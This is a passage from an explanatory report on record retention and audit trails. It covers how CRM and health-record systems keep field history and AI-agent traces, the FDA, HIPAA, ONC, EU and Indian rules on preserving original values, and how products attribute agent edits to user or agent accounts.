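Salesforce's Field Audit Trail add-on copies entries into a separate store called FieldHistoryArchive and keeps them until the customer deletes them. A superseded Salesforce page gives a limit of ten years, which older articles may still repeat. The current documentation describes access to the archive as "API only", so somebody has to write a query or use a program that sends one.

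A sales manager checking last week's run has little need for the archive, because the entries are still in the History list on each opportunity's page. The archive matters when someone discovers a mistake late. Suppose Northfield's renewal was for three years, and at the next renewal the customer says the price should have been 48,000. The manager opens the old opportunity and finds no entry for Amount from the day of the run, just as if nobody had tracked the field. If the company bought the add-on, the entry may well still exist, but the manager has to know about the archive and ask an administrator or developer to search it.

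Some companies buy a screen for viewing the archive. Own's *Salesforce Field History Tracking and History Retention Policies* advertises one called Own Secure. It is cheaper for an administrator to save a query that looks up a record's archived entries by its identifier, and to tell managers they can ask for it.

Salesforce's list of objects that can have an archiving policy under the add-on includes accounts, contacts, leads, cases and opportunities, but not tasks or events. If an agent logs its calls as tasks, the company should not expect the archive to hold their history. The timing also differs in a sandbox, a copy of the system used for testing, where Salesforce archives entries after one month by default. A team that returns to an agent's test results after six weeks may have to query the archive to see what the agent changed.

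### Agent traces usually expire first

A reviewer who wants to know why an agent made a change needs the agent trace, and most products keep traces for weeks rather than years. Agent 365, Microsoft's platform for managing agents, deletes its data on agents' runs, tool use and errors after 30 days. Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, also keeps agents' conversations for 30 days by default. Treasure Data, a customer data platform, keeps them for 28 days by default, and administrators can choose 14 or 60 instead, according to its *Chat Data Retention Policy*. Datadog, another monitoring company, keeps traces from language-model applications for 15 days by default and up to 90 on some plans, according to *データ保持期間*, the Japanese edition of its list of retention periods.

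It is less clear how long Agentforce, Salesforce's own platform for agents, keeps its logs. A user who answered the forum question *How to save a user's conversation log with an AgentForce employee agent?* wrote that its event logs keep information for seven days. The nearest official figure is in Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)*, which describes an interface that returns the full trace of a session, including its messages, model calls and actions, but only if the session started within the previous 72 hours. That limit applies to exporting traces, not storing them, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the seven-day figure. A company that relies on this interface should export traces at least every two days, one session per request. It also has to turn on session tracing before the run, because Salesforce collects the data only after tracing is on.

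Suppose the agent updated the 40 opportunities on 30 June and the company keeps traces for 30 days. On 20 August, Northfield disputes its invoice for 52,000. The 51-day-old field history is intact, but the trace expired three weeks earlier.

| Question on 20 August | Can the company still answer it? |
|---|---|
| What was the amount before the run? | Yes, 48,000, from the field history |
| When did it change, and through which account? | Yes, from the field history |
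| Which customer's call notes did the agent read? | No |
| Did the agent send 52,000, or did an automation alter the figure? | Often not |
| What exactly did the manager ask for? | Only if someone kept the request |
| Did the agent report a problem with this record? | Only if someone kept its report |

The company can correct the amount, but it can't confirm that the agent confused two customers with similar names, so it can't be sure the amounts for the other 39 opportunities are right. With the trace, a reviewer could have listed the notes the agent opened for each record and looked for mismatches. Instead, someone has to compare every amount with the right call notes by hand.

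Companies that pay for Salesforce's Event Monitoring also have activity log files, which Salesforce keeps for a year by default. These may help establish what an account was doing at a given time. But Salesforce warns that they are not durable or a system of record, so they are a poor substitute for a saved trace.

A HubSpot deal can have the opposite mismatch, where the history covers less time than the agent's trace. If an agent rewrites a property every hour, the history covers only 20 hours, while the trace may cover 30 days. The trace shows the reviewer every value the agent tried to write, but it includes the salesperson's original value only if the agent read the property before changing it. For edits older than 20 hours, the reviewer also has no independent record to check the trace against.

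Langfuse, which makes software for recording and testing language-model applications, says its retention policy applies to traces even if they are linked from elsewhere, so a saved link may lead to a deleted trace. A company that writes a trace's identifier into each edited record should also copy the trace to its own storage before the retention period ends.

### The case for deletion

Keeping the full history would remove most of these problems, but it takes up storage and preserves personal details that people have since removed from the records. More people also get the chance to read a history the longer it is kept. Microsoft cites lower storage costs and compliance with privacy laws as reasons to delete old entries automatically.

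Old entries can also be less protected than current ones. If a Salesforce customer turns on the platform's encryption, phone numbers already in the archive stay unencrypted until the customer asks Salesforce to encrypt and archive them again, and then deletes the original copy.

There is good reason to delete traces sooner than field histories. A history entry for Amount contains two numbers, while the trace of the same edit may contain the full notes of a customer's call, including remarks about other people that never reached the CRM. But many products keep traces for only about a month by default, even if an organization usually takes longer to discover its errors.

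### Setting the period from how late errors surface

A company can base the period on its own past mistakes, subject to any legal minimum. It takes a sample of corrections to its records and works out, for each one, the number of days between the wrong entry and its discovery. Suppose that a sales team does this for 100 corrections and finds:

| Days after the wrong entry | Errors discovered by then |
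|---|---|
| 7 | 60 |
| 30 | 82 |
| 120 | 95 |
| 400 | 99 |

If this team keeps traces for 30 days, it will have no trace for 18 of the 100 errors when it discovers them. Keeping traces for 120 days would reduce that to five. The team also needs time to investigate, so it could reasonably keep traces for 150 days and field history for 430 days. Salesforce's standard 18 months of field history is long enough for this, but Kustomer's 90 days is too short.

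The same calculation shows how often an agent can safely write to a field with a revision cap. If a deal property keeps 20 revisions and the team needs 150 days of changes, the agent and everyone else together can change it at most once every seven and a half days on average. If the agent must write daily, the team needs to export the history regularly.

A sample like this makes errors seem to surface sooner than they do. It leaves out errors that nobody has found yet, and errors found after the relevant entries had expired, because nobody could tell when they began. A team can use its business calendar to check for missing cases. A wrong price may surface at the first invoice, a wrong close date at the end of the quarter, and wrong renewal terms only when the contract runs out. If contracts last three years, the team should expect some errors to take that long to surface, even if its sample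 contains none.

One retention period rarely suits every field. The company could keep the history of amounts and contract terms until after the next renewal, and delete the history of a nightly score after a month if its system allows that. It could also copy only the traces of runs that changed amounts or contract terms into longer-term storage, and let the rest expire on the usual schedule.

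## Rules that keep the original value available after an amendment

A sales team can choose how long to keep most of what its CRM holds. Drug makers, hospitals and Indian companies have less freedom because the law governs what must remain of some records after an amendment, which is a correction that leaves the earlier content available. Most of these laws predate AI agents and don't mention them, so applying them to an agent's edits takes some interpretation.

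### The FDA's rule on audit trails

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had rules for electronic records since 1997. They form Part 11 of the federal food and drug regulations, and eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) gives the text as of 6 August 2026. Part 11 applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require a company to keep, or that a company submits to the agency. It covers a drug maker's batch records but not its sales forecasts. It can also apply to records in a CRM, for instance when a device maker uses one to keep the complaint files that the FDA requires.

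Paragraph 11.10(e) makes four demands:

- The system must generate a secure, time-stamped audit trail that independently records the date and time of "operator entries and actions" that create, modify or delete records.
- A change must not obscure information that was recorded earlier.
- The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as it has to keep the record.
- The FDA must be able to review and copy it.

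The paragraph doesn't mention old values, but the second requirement implies keeping them, because a system that logs only the fact of a change loses the field's previous value.

Salesforce's standard field history would not be enough for a complaint that a company must keep for five years. It isn't kept long enough, doesn't store the earlier wording of long text fields, and disappears if the agent deletes the record. The word "independently" also rules out using the agent's own summary as the audit trail.

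### How far the FDA enforces it

In September 2003 the FDA announced a non-binding guidance document, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (FDA, 2003). In it, the FDA said it would interpret the scope of Part 11 narrowly and did not intend to enforce the requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying while it re-examined them. Companies still had to comply with the underlying rules for each kind of record, which the FDA calls predicate rules.

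How much the guidance relaxed the requirements therefore depends on the record. For laboratory safety studies, a predicate rule (21 CFR 58.130(e)) prohibits changes that obscure the original entry and requires each change to include a reason, a date and the name of the person responsible. A laboratory that let an agent overwrite its data would break that rule regardless of how the FDA enforced Part 11.

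In 2003 the FDA expected to write new rules. It has since amended other sections of Part 11, but the eCFR shows no amendment to section 11.10. However, in 2018 the agency advised drug manufacturers to review the audit trail for critical data before approving a record, and in its 2024 guidance on clinical investigations it recommended recording why changes were made, as well as who made them and when. A company that reads only the 2003 document would probably underestimate what an inspector will ask for.

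### When a patient asks for an amendment

US health records come under a different law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its privacy rule lets patients ask a hospital, clinic or insurer to amend information about them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020) sets out the procedure.

For example, a patient's chart might list a penicillin allergy because of a childhood rash that she now believes a virus caused. If the hospital receives her request to amend the entry on 1 March, it must act within 60 days, by 30 April. It can extend that deadline once, by up to 30 days, if it tells her in writing the reason for the delay and the date by which it will act.

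If the hospital agrees to an amendment, it must at least identify the affected records and append the amendment or link to it. It must make reasonable efforts to inform people who may rely on the old information, such as a pharmacy the patient names.

The hospital may refuse if the entry is accurate and complete, if somebody else created it and is still available to correct it, or if it falls outside the records that the patient may inspect. She can then submit a statement of disagreement, and the hospital can write a rebuttal. The hospital attaches or links the request, the refusal, her statement and any rebuttal to the record. Whenever it later discloses the disputed information, it must include this material or an accurate summary. If she submits no statement, the hospital includes the request and refusal in later disclosures only if she asks.

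This procedure shows later readers the disagreement clearly, but it applies only when a patient requests the change, not when a nurse or an agent corrects an apparent error unprompted. It therefore covers an agent that processes patients' requests for a hospital, and such an agent would skip most of the procedure if it only replaced the value in the allergy field. A reviewer of such a run should look for the attached amendment and the notices to others as well as the new value.

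### What certified health record software must do

HIPAA imposes duties on hospitals and insurers, and a second set of rules applies to the companies that make their software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs a certification programme for health record systems. Hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so nearly all of them use it.

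The relevant criteria are in 45 CFR 170.315(d):

- **Amendments.** ONC's *Amendments* (2024) requires software that lets a user select the affected record and append an accepted amendment or a link to it. For a refusal, the user must be able to attach or link the request and the denial.
- **Audit log.** Under ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance* (2025), the technology must not be able to change, overwrite or delete log entries, and it must be able to detect alteration of the log. If the product allows anyone to switch logging off, only a limited set of users may do so.
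- **Content of the log.** According to ONC's *Auditing actions on health information*, the log must make it possible to identify the information before and after a change. A pointer to the original data is one acceptable method, and developers may choose the format.
- **Reports.** ONC's *Audit report(s)* (2021) requires a report for a chosen period, with sortable entries. A reviewer could use one to find what changed while an agent was running.

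The audit-log criterion prevents the health record software from altering its own log, but a database administrator may be able to access it another way. In *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, Buta raises the same problem for drug and device records, pointing out that many systems only add rows to the audit table, yet anyone with enough database privileges can edit or delete a row directly without leaving a trace.

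His remedy is a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. Each row of the audit table stores its own hash, which the system computes from the row's content together with the previous row's hash:

H₂ = hash(content of row 2, H₁)

H₃ = hash(content of row 3, H₂)

If someone changes an old value in row 2, the row's recomputed hash no longer matches H₂, so a program that checks the rows in order will find the change.

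Buta concedes that the FDA rule doesn't require hash chains. His claim that they prove no row has changed is too strong. Someone who controls the whole table could edit row 2 and recompute every later hash, and the check would then pass. Keeping a copy of the latest hash where that person can't change it would expose the edit. Buta suggests something close to this, signing the latest hash each day with a key kept offline, but as a defence against backdating. Before doing any of this, a company should make sure its agent's account has no administrator rights over the history.

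### Whether the certification criteria still stand

In December 2025, ONC's proposed HTI-5 rule called for removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed the criteria on audit logs, audit reports and amendments among those to be removed as soon as the final rule took effect. The American Hospital Association objected that dropping the privacy and security criteria could shift risk and cost from developers to health care providers, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

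ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective 28 December, removed 14 criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed to remove. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that ONC retained every privacy and security criterion, including the one for amendments. Articles based on the proposal may still describe the amendment criterion as abolished.

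The privacy and security certification criteria may not remain in place for long. ONC said it would consider its approach to them in future rulemaking, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), and the next proposal could appear before the end of 2026. If the criteria were removed, HIPAA would still require hospitals to append amendments, but hospitals would have to check for themselves, or write into their contracts, that the software can do this.

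### Medicines in the EU and company accounts in India

Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice covers computer systems used in making medicines. Under the version in force, which dates from 2011, manufacturers should consider, based on a risk assessment, building an audit trail of relevant changes and deletions into these systems. They should also document the reason for each change or deletion.

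The European Medicines Agency's inspectors and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, released a draft replacement for Annex 11 on 7 July 2025 and took comments until 7 October, according to *Annex 11 Draft* (2025). The annex would grow from five pages to 19 and gain a section on audit trails, according to NSF's *Revised EU PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI*. GMP Insiders' *2025 EU GMP Draft Updates* summarises the new requirement as secure, tamper-evident audit trails that link entries to users.

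GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*, the latest report on the draft's progress, is undated but refers to other guidance planned for 2026. When it was written, the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments and expected to finish reviewing them "over the summer". Manufacturers have to follow the 2011 text until a final version takes effect, and the draft is useful mainly as a guide to what inspectors want.

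India's Companies (Accounts) Rules, 2014 apply a similar idea to ordinary business. Since 1 April 2023, a company that keeps its books on accounting software has had to use software that records an audit trail of every transaction and a dated log of each change. The software must not let anyone disable the audit trail. The company's auditor has to report whether the audit trail operated throughout the year and whether anyone tampered with it.

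India's rule is stricter than ONC's on one point, because ONC lets a limited set of users switch logging off. An agent's edits can also fall under different legal rules within a single task. If Northfield, the customer in the earlier example, were buying from an Indian company, an agent could change the renewal from 48,000 to 52,000 in the CRM without touching the books of account. If the agent then corrected the invoice in the accounting software, the edit-log rule would apply to the invoice change.

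### Retained values and visible values

A system retains an old value if somebody can still retrieve it. The value is visible if someone reading the record normally will see it, or at least see that it exists. A system can retain an old value for years without making it visible to the people who use the record.

Consider a hospital agent that reads referral letters and updates patients' charts. A letter about one patient lists his medicines and says nothing about allergies. The agent wrongly infers that he has none and changes the allergy field from "penicillin, rash" to "none known". Two weeks later a doctor opens the chart to treat him for a chest infection. What she sees depends on how the software presents the change:

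| Design | What the doctor sees | Where the old value is |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite with an administrator-only log | "None known" | In a log that she cannot open |
| Struck-through text | "Penicillin, rash" with a line through it, then "none known", the date and the account | On the chart |
| Dated addendum | "Penicillin, rash", followed by "Addendum, 4 May: none known, from referral letter" | On the chart, as the original entry |

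All three designs keep the old value, so if the patient has a reaction and the hospital investigates, an administrator can find out what the field contained before 4 May. But only the second and third designs give the doctor a reason to ask him about penicillin before she prescribes it. With the first, she sees "none known", just as she would on the chart of a patient who had never reported an allergy.

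Prescribing software usually checks the coded value in the allergy field and ignores the surrounding text. After an overwrite or a strike-through, the coded value is probably "none known", so no warning appears when the doctor orders penicillin. After an addendum, the original code may still be in place and the warning may still work. But if the correction is right, that warning is about an allergy the patient doesn't have, and it will keep appearing until somebody changes the code.

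A chart that displayed every old phone number and outdated blood-pressure reading would be tiring to read, and a doctor might stop noticing the crossed-out lines. A hospital could reasonably show old values on the chart only for fields where a wrong value can hurt someone quickly, such as allergies, doses and diagnoses, and keep the rest in the log.

The law mostly requires only that the original value be retained. Part 11 prohibits changes that "obscure" earlier information, but keeping that information in a log seems to be enough, at least for the drug and device records the regulation covers. It requires a signature's details to appear in every readable form of the record, including printouts, whereas the audit trail only has to be available to the FDA. ONC leaves the format of the log to developers. HIPAA's "append or link" requirement is closer to a rule about visibility, but it concerns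 amendments requested by patients, and the agent in this example acted on a letter. Overwriting the value and keeping the original in an administrator-only log may therefore be lawful, even though it is the most dangerous of the three designs for this patient.

One certification criterion helped make conflicting values visible. Under the eCFR text from before HTI-5, when a hospital received a referral summary, certified software had to be able to show allergy lists from at least two sources in a single view, with the source and last modification date of each entry. A clinician could have seen the hospital's "none known" alongside a family doctor's "penicillin, rash". HTI-5 drops the requirement to display the two together, which ONC justified as allowing more flexible workflows, according to the National Law Review. Developers can keep the feature, and hospitals that let agents edit allergy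 lists have a good reason to ask for it.

### Whether an agent's edit is an operator's action

The audit-trail sentence in the FDA's Part 11 refers to operators, but Part 11 doesn't define "operator". If the term is read broadly, anything that enters data through an account is an operator, so the audit trail must include the agent's edits. If it is read narrowly, an operator is a person, so the user who invoked the agent is the operator even if the agent chose the value.

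The next sentence of the rule forbids "record changes" from obscuring earlier information, whoever makes them, so a company would gain little by arguing that an agent's edit has no operator. Paragraph 11.10(g) also requires checks to ensure that only authorised individuals can alter a record. If no individual was responsible for the agent's edit, the company would have trouble explaining who had authorised it. The cautious course is to log every edit the agent makes and the user who invoked the agent.

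ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance* explains that under the audit-log criterion, a user can be a health professional, a member of office staff, or a software program or service that interacts directly with the certified product. An AI agent that edits a patient's chart by interacting directly with the product fits this description well, although ONC wrote it with older kinds of software in mind. ONC also says that the log must support a forensic reconstruction of the sequence of changes to the chart.

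More recently, ONC proposed in HTI-5 to state that autonomous AI systems fall within the "access" and "use" of electronic health information, but it did not adopt the wording. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) adds that the existing requirements still apply when automated technology is involved. The proposal concerned information blocking (unreasonably withholding health data from those entitled to it), so ONC's decision not to adopt it doesn't affect the audit-log criterion.

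European regulators have been more restrictive. According to GMP Insiders, the draft of Annex 11 covers only static AI models, which do not keep learning during use. A companion draft on AI, Annex 22, would bar large language models from critical manufacturing applications. If both drafts became final unchanged, a drug maker in the EU would struggle to justify using an agent to edit batch records, however good the audit trail.

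### Who signs, and who gives the reason

An agent cannot sign a record under Part 11. The eCFR text defines an electronic signature as the legally binding equivalent of an individual's handwritten signature, and each one must be unique to one person. An agent can't use a colleague's password either, because only the owner may use a password-based signature. The controls must ensure that nobody else can use it without at least two people working together, and an agent that could sign alone with stored credentials would bypass that requirement.

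A person can sign after the agent has finished. The signature must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and its meaning, such as authorship, review or approval. For an agent's edit, "review" is usually more accurate than "authorship", but only if the person has read the change, which is unlikely if they signed 240 changes in one minute.

Many edits need no signature, and the audit-trail rule applies to them all the same. Whether they need a reason depends on the record:

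| Rule | Is a reason for the change required? |
|---|---|
| FDA, 21 CFR 11.10(e) | No |
| FDA, laboratory safety studies | Yes |
| EU, Annex 11 (2011) | Yes, for changes to relevant manufacturing data |
| HIPAA, amendments | The hospital may require the patient to give one |
| India, accounting edit log | The rule mentions the change and its date, but no reason |

An agent can easily write "Updated per referral letter" in the reason field beside the change to "none known", and a hurried reviewer could take that as support for the edit, although the letter didn't mention allergies. The agent wrote the reason, so it is not independent evidence in the way that the old value and the time are. A reason is much more useful if it identifies the letter and the sentence the agent relied on, because a reviewer can then look for the sentence and find that it does not exist.

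### AI-drafted clinical notes

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. The clinician edits the draft and signs it, and afterwards it may not be possible to see what the AI wrote.

Whether the scribe's original draft remains available after a clinician corrects it depends largely on where the draft is stored. If the scribe saves it in the patient's chart as an unsigned note, the clinician's corrections are changes to the chart, and ONC's requirement that the log support reconstructing such changes seems to apply. If the draft stays in the scribe's own application until the clinician approves it, the chart receives only the edited text, and the note's history begins with that version, under the clinician's name. The draft then lasts only as long as the scribe's supplier keeps it. ONC's criteria on logs and amendments don't mention drafts, so a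 hospital has to settle this with its supplier.

Drafts are worth keeping for a while because they record the AI's mistakes. In a randomised trial of two AI scribes at UCLA Health, published in 2025, doctors reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies. If a scribe writes "no known allergies" and the doctor changes it to "penicillin, rash", the signed note is correct, but without the draft the hospital can't tell that the scribe made a mistake or whether it keeps making the same one. If the signed note is wrong, the draft shows whether the AI or the doctor introduced the error.

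There are sensible objections to keeping the draft. It may contain remarks the patient did not want on file and statements the doctor rejected as false. If it remains in the chart, another clinician or a summarising agent could copy a false statement into a new note. Lawyers might also treat a rejected draft as evidence of what the doctor believed. A hospital can avoid the most serious of these problems by keeping drafts outside the chart, limiting access to the people who check the scribe, and deleting the drafts after a fixed period.

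### Rectification and erasure

Privacy law can conflict with keeping the original value. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay and, in some circumstances, to have data erased. If an organisation corrects a field but keeps the wrong value in the field's history, it still holds the inaccurate data. HIPAA avoids much of this conflict because it gives patients a right to amendment but no general right to erasure.

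The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply where an organisation needs the data to comply with a legal obligation, or to establish or defend legal claims, and there is a further exception for some public-health purposes. The right to rectification includes completing a record with a supplementary statement, much like an addendum. A drug maker that must preserve its original entries can rely on the legal-obligation exception, but a sales team usually can't, because no comparable law requires it to keep a contact's former phone number.

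Another reply is that an old value can be accurate as history. Even after the hospital restores the penicillin allergy, it is still true that the chart showed "none known" on 4 May, and this explains why a doctor prescribed what she did on 18 May. The UK's data protection regulator takes this view of misdiagnoses, which may stay in a patient's record because they explain the treatment given. The argument works if the record clearly marks the value as superseded, but it doesn't justify keeping the value for longer than anyone could need the explanation.

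The hardest case is when an agent confuses two people with similar names, a mistake agents are prone to. If it writes one patient's psychiatric diagnosis into another's chart, a visible amendment will expose that diagnosis to everyone who opens the wrong chart, perhaps including the second patient. Removing all trace of it would be little better, since someone may already have acted on it. The hospital can keep the full entry in a restricted log and leave a note on the chart that it removed another person's diagnosis on a given date. Clinicians then know that the chart was wrong for a time, but they can't see the diagnosis there.

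A company can treat a CRM history the same way, deleting the old value but keeping a record of which field changed, when, and by which account. Not every product allows this. Dataverse's deletion commands, for example, can't blank out one value, so fulfilling a request to erase a single phone number could also delete the history of everything else an agent did to that contact. Before running such a command, an administrator can export the other entries from the agent's run and store them without the phone number.

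## Telling an agent's edits from a person's

Before an administrator can export or delete the entries from an agent's run, someone has to identify them. The actor shown on each entry may not be the one who chose the new value, because an agent can work through someone else's account.

### Borrowed accounts and agent accounts

An agent needs an account in the record system before it can change anything there. It may borrow the account of the invoking user, or it may have an agent account, which is a user account that belongs to the agent and not to a person. Some connections use the account of whoever set them up. In the example of the 40 opportunities, the entry for Northfield's amount would look different in each case:

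| Account the agent works through | Actor on the entry | What the entry hides |
|---|---|---|
| The invoking user's | The sales manager | That an agent made the change |
| An agent account | The agent | Who asked for the change |
| That of the person who set up the connection | An administrator, for instance | Both |

Suppose the agent uses the manager's account, and the manager corrects three other opportunities by hand during the run. All the entries then have the manager's name. Speed is a clue when there are 240 changes in a few minutes, because nobody types that fast, but it doesn't help when the agent changes a single field.

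Giving an agent its own account distinguishes its edits from people's, but the history then doesn't show who requested them. If fifty salespeople use the same agent, every edit they request appears under its name. The agent may also have rights that some of them lack. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* gives this as a reason to use an agent account, because a run that needs high privileges can then succeed for a user who doesn't have them. A salesperson who isn't allowed to change a deal's amount might therefore get the agent to do it, and the history would name only the agent.

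Using the account behind the connection is the worst of the three. *How can I modify the Created By and Updated By fields* (abhinay_pandey, 2026) describes call-centre software that writes notes to ServiceNow with one stored access token. The records name the person who set up the integration instead of the employee who took the call. An AI agent connected the same way could put an administrator's name on 240 changes that the administrator knew nothing about.

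### What the products do by default

By default, a ServiceNow agent runs as whoever invoked it, a setting called "dynamic user". The alternative, "AI user", gives the agent a dedicated identity with fixed roles, and ServiceNow recommends it only where there is a specific need. Every agent and every workflow has its own setting, so a workflow that combines two agents can leave entries under two names. An automated trigger or another agent may also invoke the agent, and a dynamic user then has no person's identity to take directly.

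Glean, a company whose agents work across a customer's other applications, also uses the invoking user's identity by default. Glean's *Agent identity* says the agent's actions are then "indistinguishable" from the user's. An administrator can instead give the agent its own credentials. The connected application then shows the agent's account, while Glean's audit log records the person or schedule that started the run. To find out who or what started the run behind a CRM edit, a reviewer has to match the CRM entry with a line in Glean's log, which is possible only if both records still exist. Glean assigns credentials tool by tool, so an agent might edit Salesforce under its own account and another application under the user's.

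In Salesforce, every Agentforce agent has what a Salesforce blog post calls a "running user", whose identity determines what the agent can do. An employee agent is logged in as the person it is helping, according to a Salesforce training unit. For a customer-facing service agent, a Salesforce set-up guide instructs the administrator to select an agent user from a list, since members of the public have no Salesforce account the agent could use.

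Forum answers differ slightly on when an agent uses its own account and when it uses the person's. An answer to Liza on Salesforce's Trailhead forum says that service agents run as their assigned agent user and employee agents run as the logged-in user. An answer to VETHAPRASATH M says that an agent uses the person's account on any channel where the person has logged in, and the agent user on public channels. The two answers conflict for a service agent on a portal where people log in, so a company with that setup would need to test which account the agent uses.

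Agentforce Coworker, an assistant that employees can use to edit CRM records, works with the current user's permissions. Each command can cover at most 15 records, according to Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker*, so the 40 opportunities would take at least three commands. Before saving, Coworker shows the old and new values and waits for the user to confirm, as Salesforce's *Search or Create and Modify Records with Agentforce Coworker* explains. Neither help page describes the resulting history entry. It most likely names the user and looks the same as an entry for a manual edit, because Salesforce's standard field history has no field for the tool that made a change.

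One agent can appear under different names depending on how it starts. In SAP's Sales and Service Cloud, an administrator can configure a technical user for AI agents. SAP's *Changes in a case updated by CX AI Toolkit are showing the wrong user* explains that the case shows the technical user's name only when the agent starts automatically. If somebody runs the agent from the Playground, a screen for trying agents out, the case shows that person's name. SAP describes this as standard functionality.

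### Change sources in HubSpot

A change source is a label on a history entry that says which tool or process made the change. HubSpot lists more than fifty of them, as of 25 August 2026. These are the ones most likely to matter to someone checking an agent:

| HubSpot's label | What made the change | Extra detail |
|---|---|---|
| CRM UI | A person working in HubSpot | The person's name and email address |
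| Custom Agent | An agent that the customer built in HubSpot | The agent's name and its creator |
| Customer Agent | HubSpot's customer agent | The agent's configured name |
| HubSpot AI | AI inside a HubSpot tool, such as a data quality recommendation | None listed |
| Workflow | An automation | None listed |
| Integration | A connected app | None listed |

With these labels, a reviewer can tell an agent's edits from a person's even if both were made in the same minute. But the person who created a custom agent may not be the person who runs it. If a colleague in marketing built the agent in March and the sales manager ran it in June, the entry names the agent and the marketing colleague, who may not remember building it.

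The Custom Agent label is available only to accounts in a beta programme. An agent from another supplier, connected to HubSpot as an app, would probably get the Integration label, as would a nightly transfer from the accounting system. An agent that operates HubSpot through a web browser, as a person would, might well get the CRM UI label and an employee's name.

### Agent users and double names in Dataverse

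Dataverse now has several ways to mark an agent's edits. Microsoft has announced audit events for AI-assisted changes and a filter by agent type in the Audit Summary view. Its guide to managing Dataverse auditing doesn't mention these events, so a company should check that its own audit log contains one before relying on the filter.

Dataverse also has a newer type of account made for agents, called the agent user. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that the public preview would begin on 4 May and reach North America by 22 May. An administrator links the agent user to an identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, and gives it its own security role. Microsoft's *Secured and Governed your AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a sales agent that researches and updates leads. Administrators can tell its changes from those of a seller or an ordinary application. Microsoft advises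 customers to check that the agent's actions are visible in their audit process. The feature was still in preview in August, and Microsoft says that preview features aren't meant for production use.

Dataverse also has an older mechanism, impersonation, that can record both names. It lets a program with the right privilege perform an operation on a user's behalf. Microsoft's *Impersonate another user using the Web API* explains that Dataverse stores the impersonated user as the creator of a new record and uses a second field, `createdonbehalfby`, for the account the program signed in with. Updates have a matching field, `modifiedonbehalfby`.

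If an agent account impersonates the sales manager and changes Northfield's amount, Modified By contains the manager and `modifiedonbehalfby` contains the agent account that made the change. It is easy to reverse the two by reading the second field as "the person on whose behalf the change was made". The audit table has an equivalent column for the calling user in an impersonated call, according to a list of its columns from CData, a maker of database connectors. A reviewer can therefore look for both names on an individual history entry as well as on the record itself.

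Impersonation also prevents a user from gaining extra rights through the agent. Dataverse allows an operation only if both the user's account and the agent's have the necessary privilege, so a salesperson who can't change amounts could not get an impersonating agent to change them.

### Separate fields for the agent and the person

Outside business record systems, some audit logs keep the agent and the person in separate fields. When an agent acts for a user in Datadog, the product's audit log records the agent in the user field and the person in a delegator field. On screen, the event is labeled "Co-authored by user + agent". A third field records the mode. *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* defines "interactive" as a user being present and approving the action, and "autonomous" as the agent acting on a system trigger with no user involved.

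A search for everything a person did has to cover both fields. A reviewer who searches only the user field for the sales manager will miss whatever an agent did on the manager's behalf.

Datadog identifies only some agent actions. Actions from the full page of its chat agent include the new fields, but those from the smaller inline chat panel don't. Datadog doesn't yet track agents that customers build in its agent builder, and actions by other suppliers' agents look like ordinary use of an access key. An event without an agent's name may therefore still be an agent's work, in Datadog or in any record system that has only begun to label agents.

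GitHub, where programmers store and review code, also records the agent session behind an event. The fields in its *Audit log events for agents* include a session identifier, a flag for whether the actor is an agent, and the person who initiated the event. HubSpot's label shows that an agent changed Northfield's amount, but not whether it did so in the morning or afternoon run. A session identifier would identify the run and let a reviewer find the right agent trace.

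### Unrecognisable names in ServiceNow

In individual forum posts, several ServiceNow customers report finding something other than a name in the history. Their own configurations may be partly responsible.

In *How to find AI agent updated history*, divyanshupa describes building a workflow in which an agent updates an employee's medical policy. The field changes correctly, but the history shows a sys_id, the long identifier that ServiceNow gives to every record, instead of the name of whoever changed it. The customer couldn't find any record with that identifier, which was different for every run. A reply suggested searching the audit table for the agent's user account, which helps only if the agent has a recognisable one.

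Another customer, garimakharb, writes in *Ai agent studio* about using a ready-made agent that predicts which HR service a case needs. The agent works, but its work notes appear under a key instead of a name such as "AiHrAgent". In a reply, rpriyadarshy suggested that the step that writes the note puts the sys_id of the agent's user where a user name should go, and recommended looking up the key in the table of users. That could explain a key that stays the same, but the identifiers in the benefits workflow change from run to run, and an account's sys_id would not. Those identifiers may refer to something that ServiceNow creates for each run, but the thread doesn't confirm this.

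In January 2026, *Why Are AI‑Generated Work Notes Showing Null as the User?* reported that an agent's work notes were appearing under "null", a programmer's term for an empty value, although earlier notes had appeared under "AI". A second customer had the same problem in late February. The workflow used a dynamic user, so going by ServiceNow's documentation, the notes should have shown the name of the person who invoked it, but neither label identifies that person.

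These reports matter to an HR department because an employee may ask who changed her medical cover, and "null" doesn't answer her question. Agents aren't the only cause of missing names. In another forum question, *Virtual Agent creating HR cases as guest*, a customer whose chatbot opened HR cases under "guest" asked how to trace the real employees.

### Whose name belongs on the change

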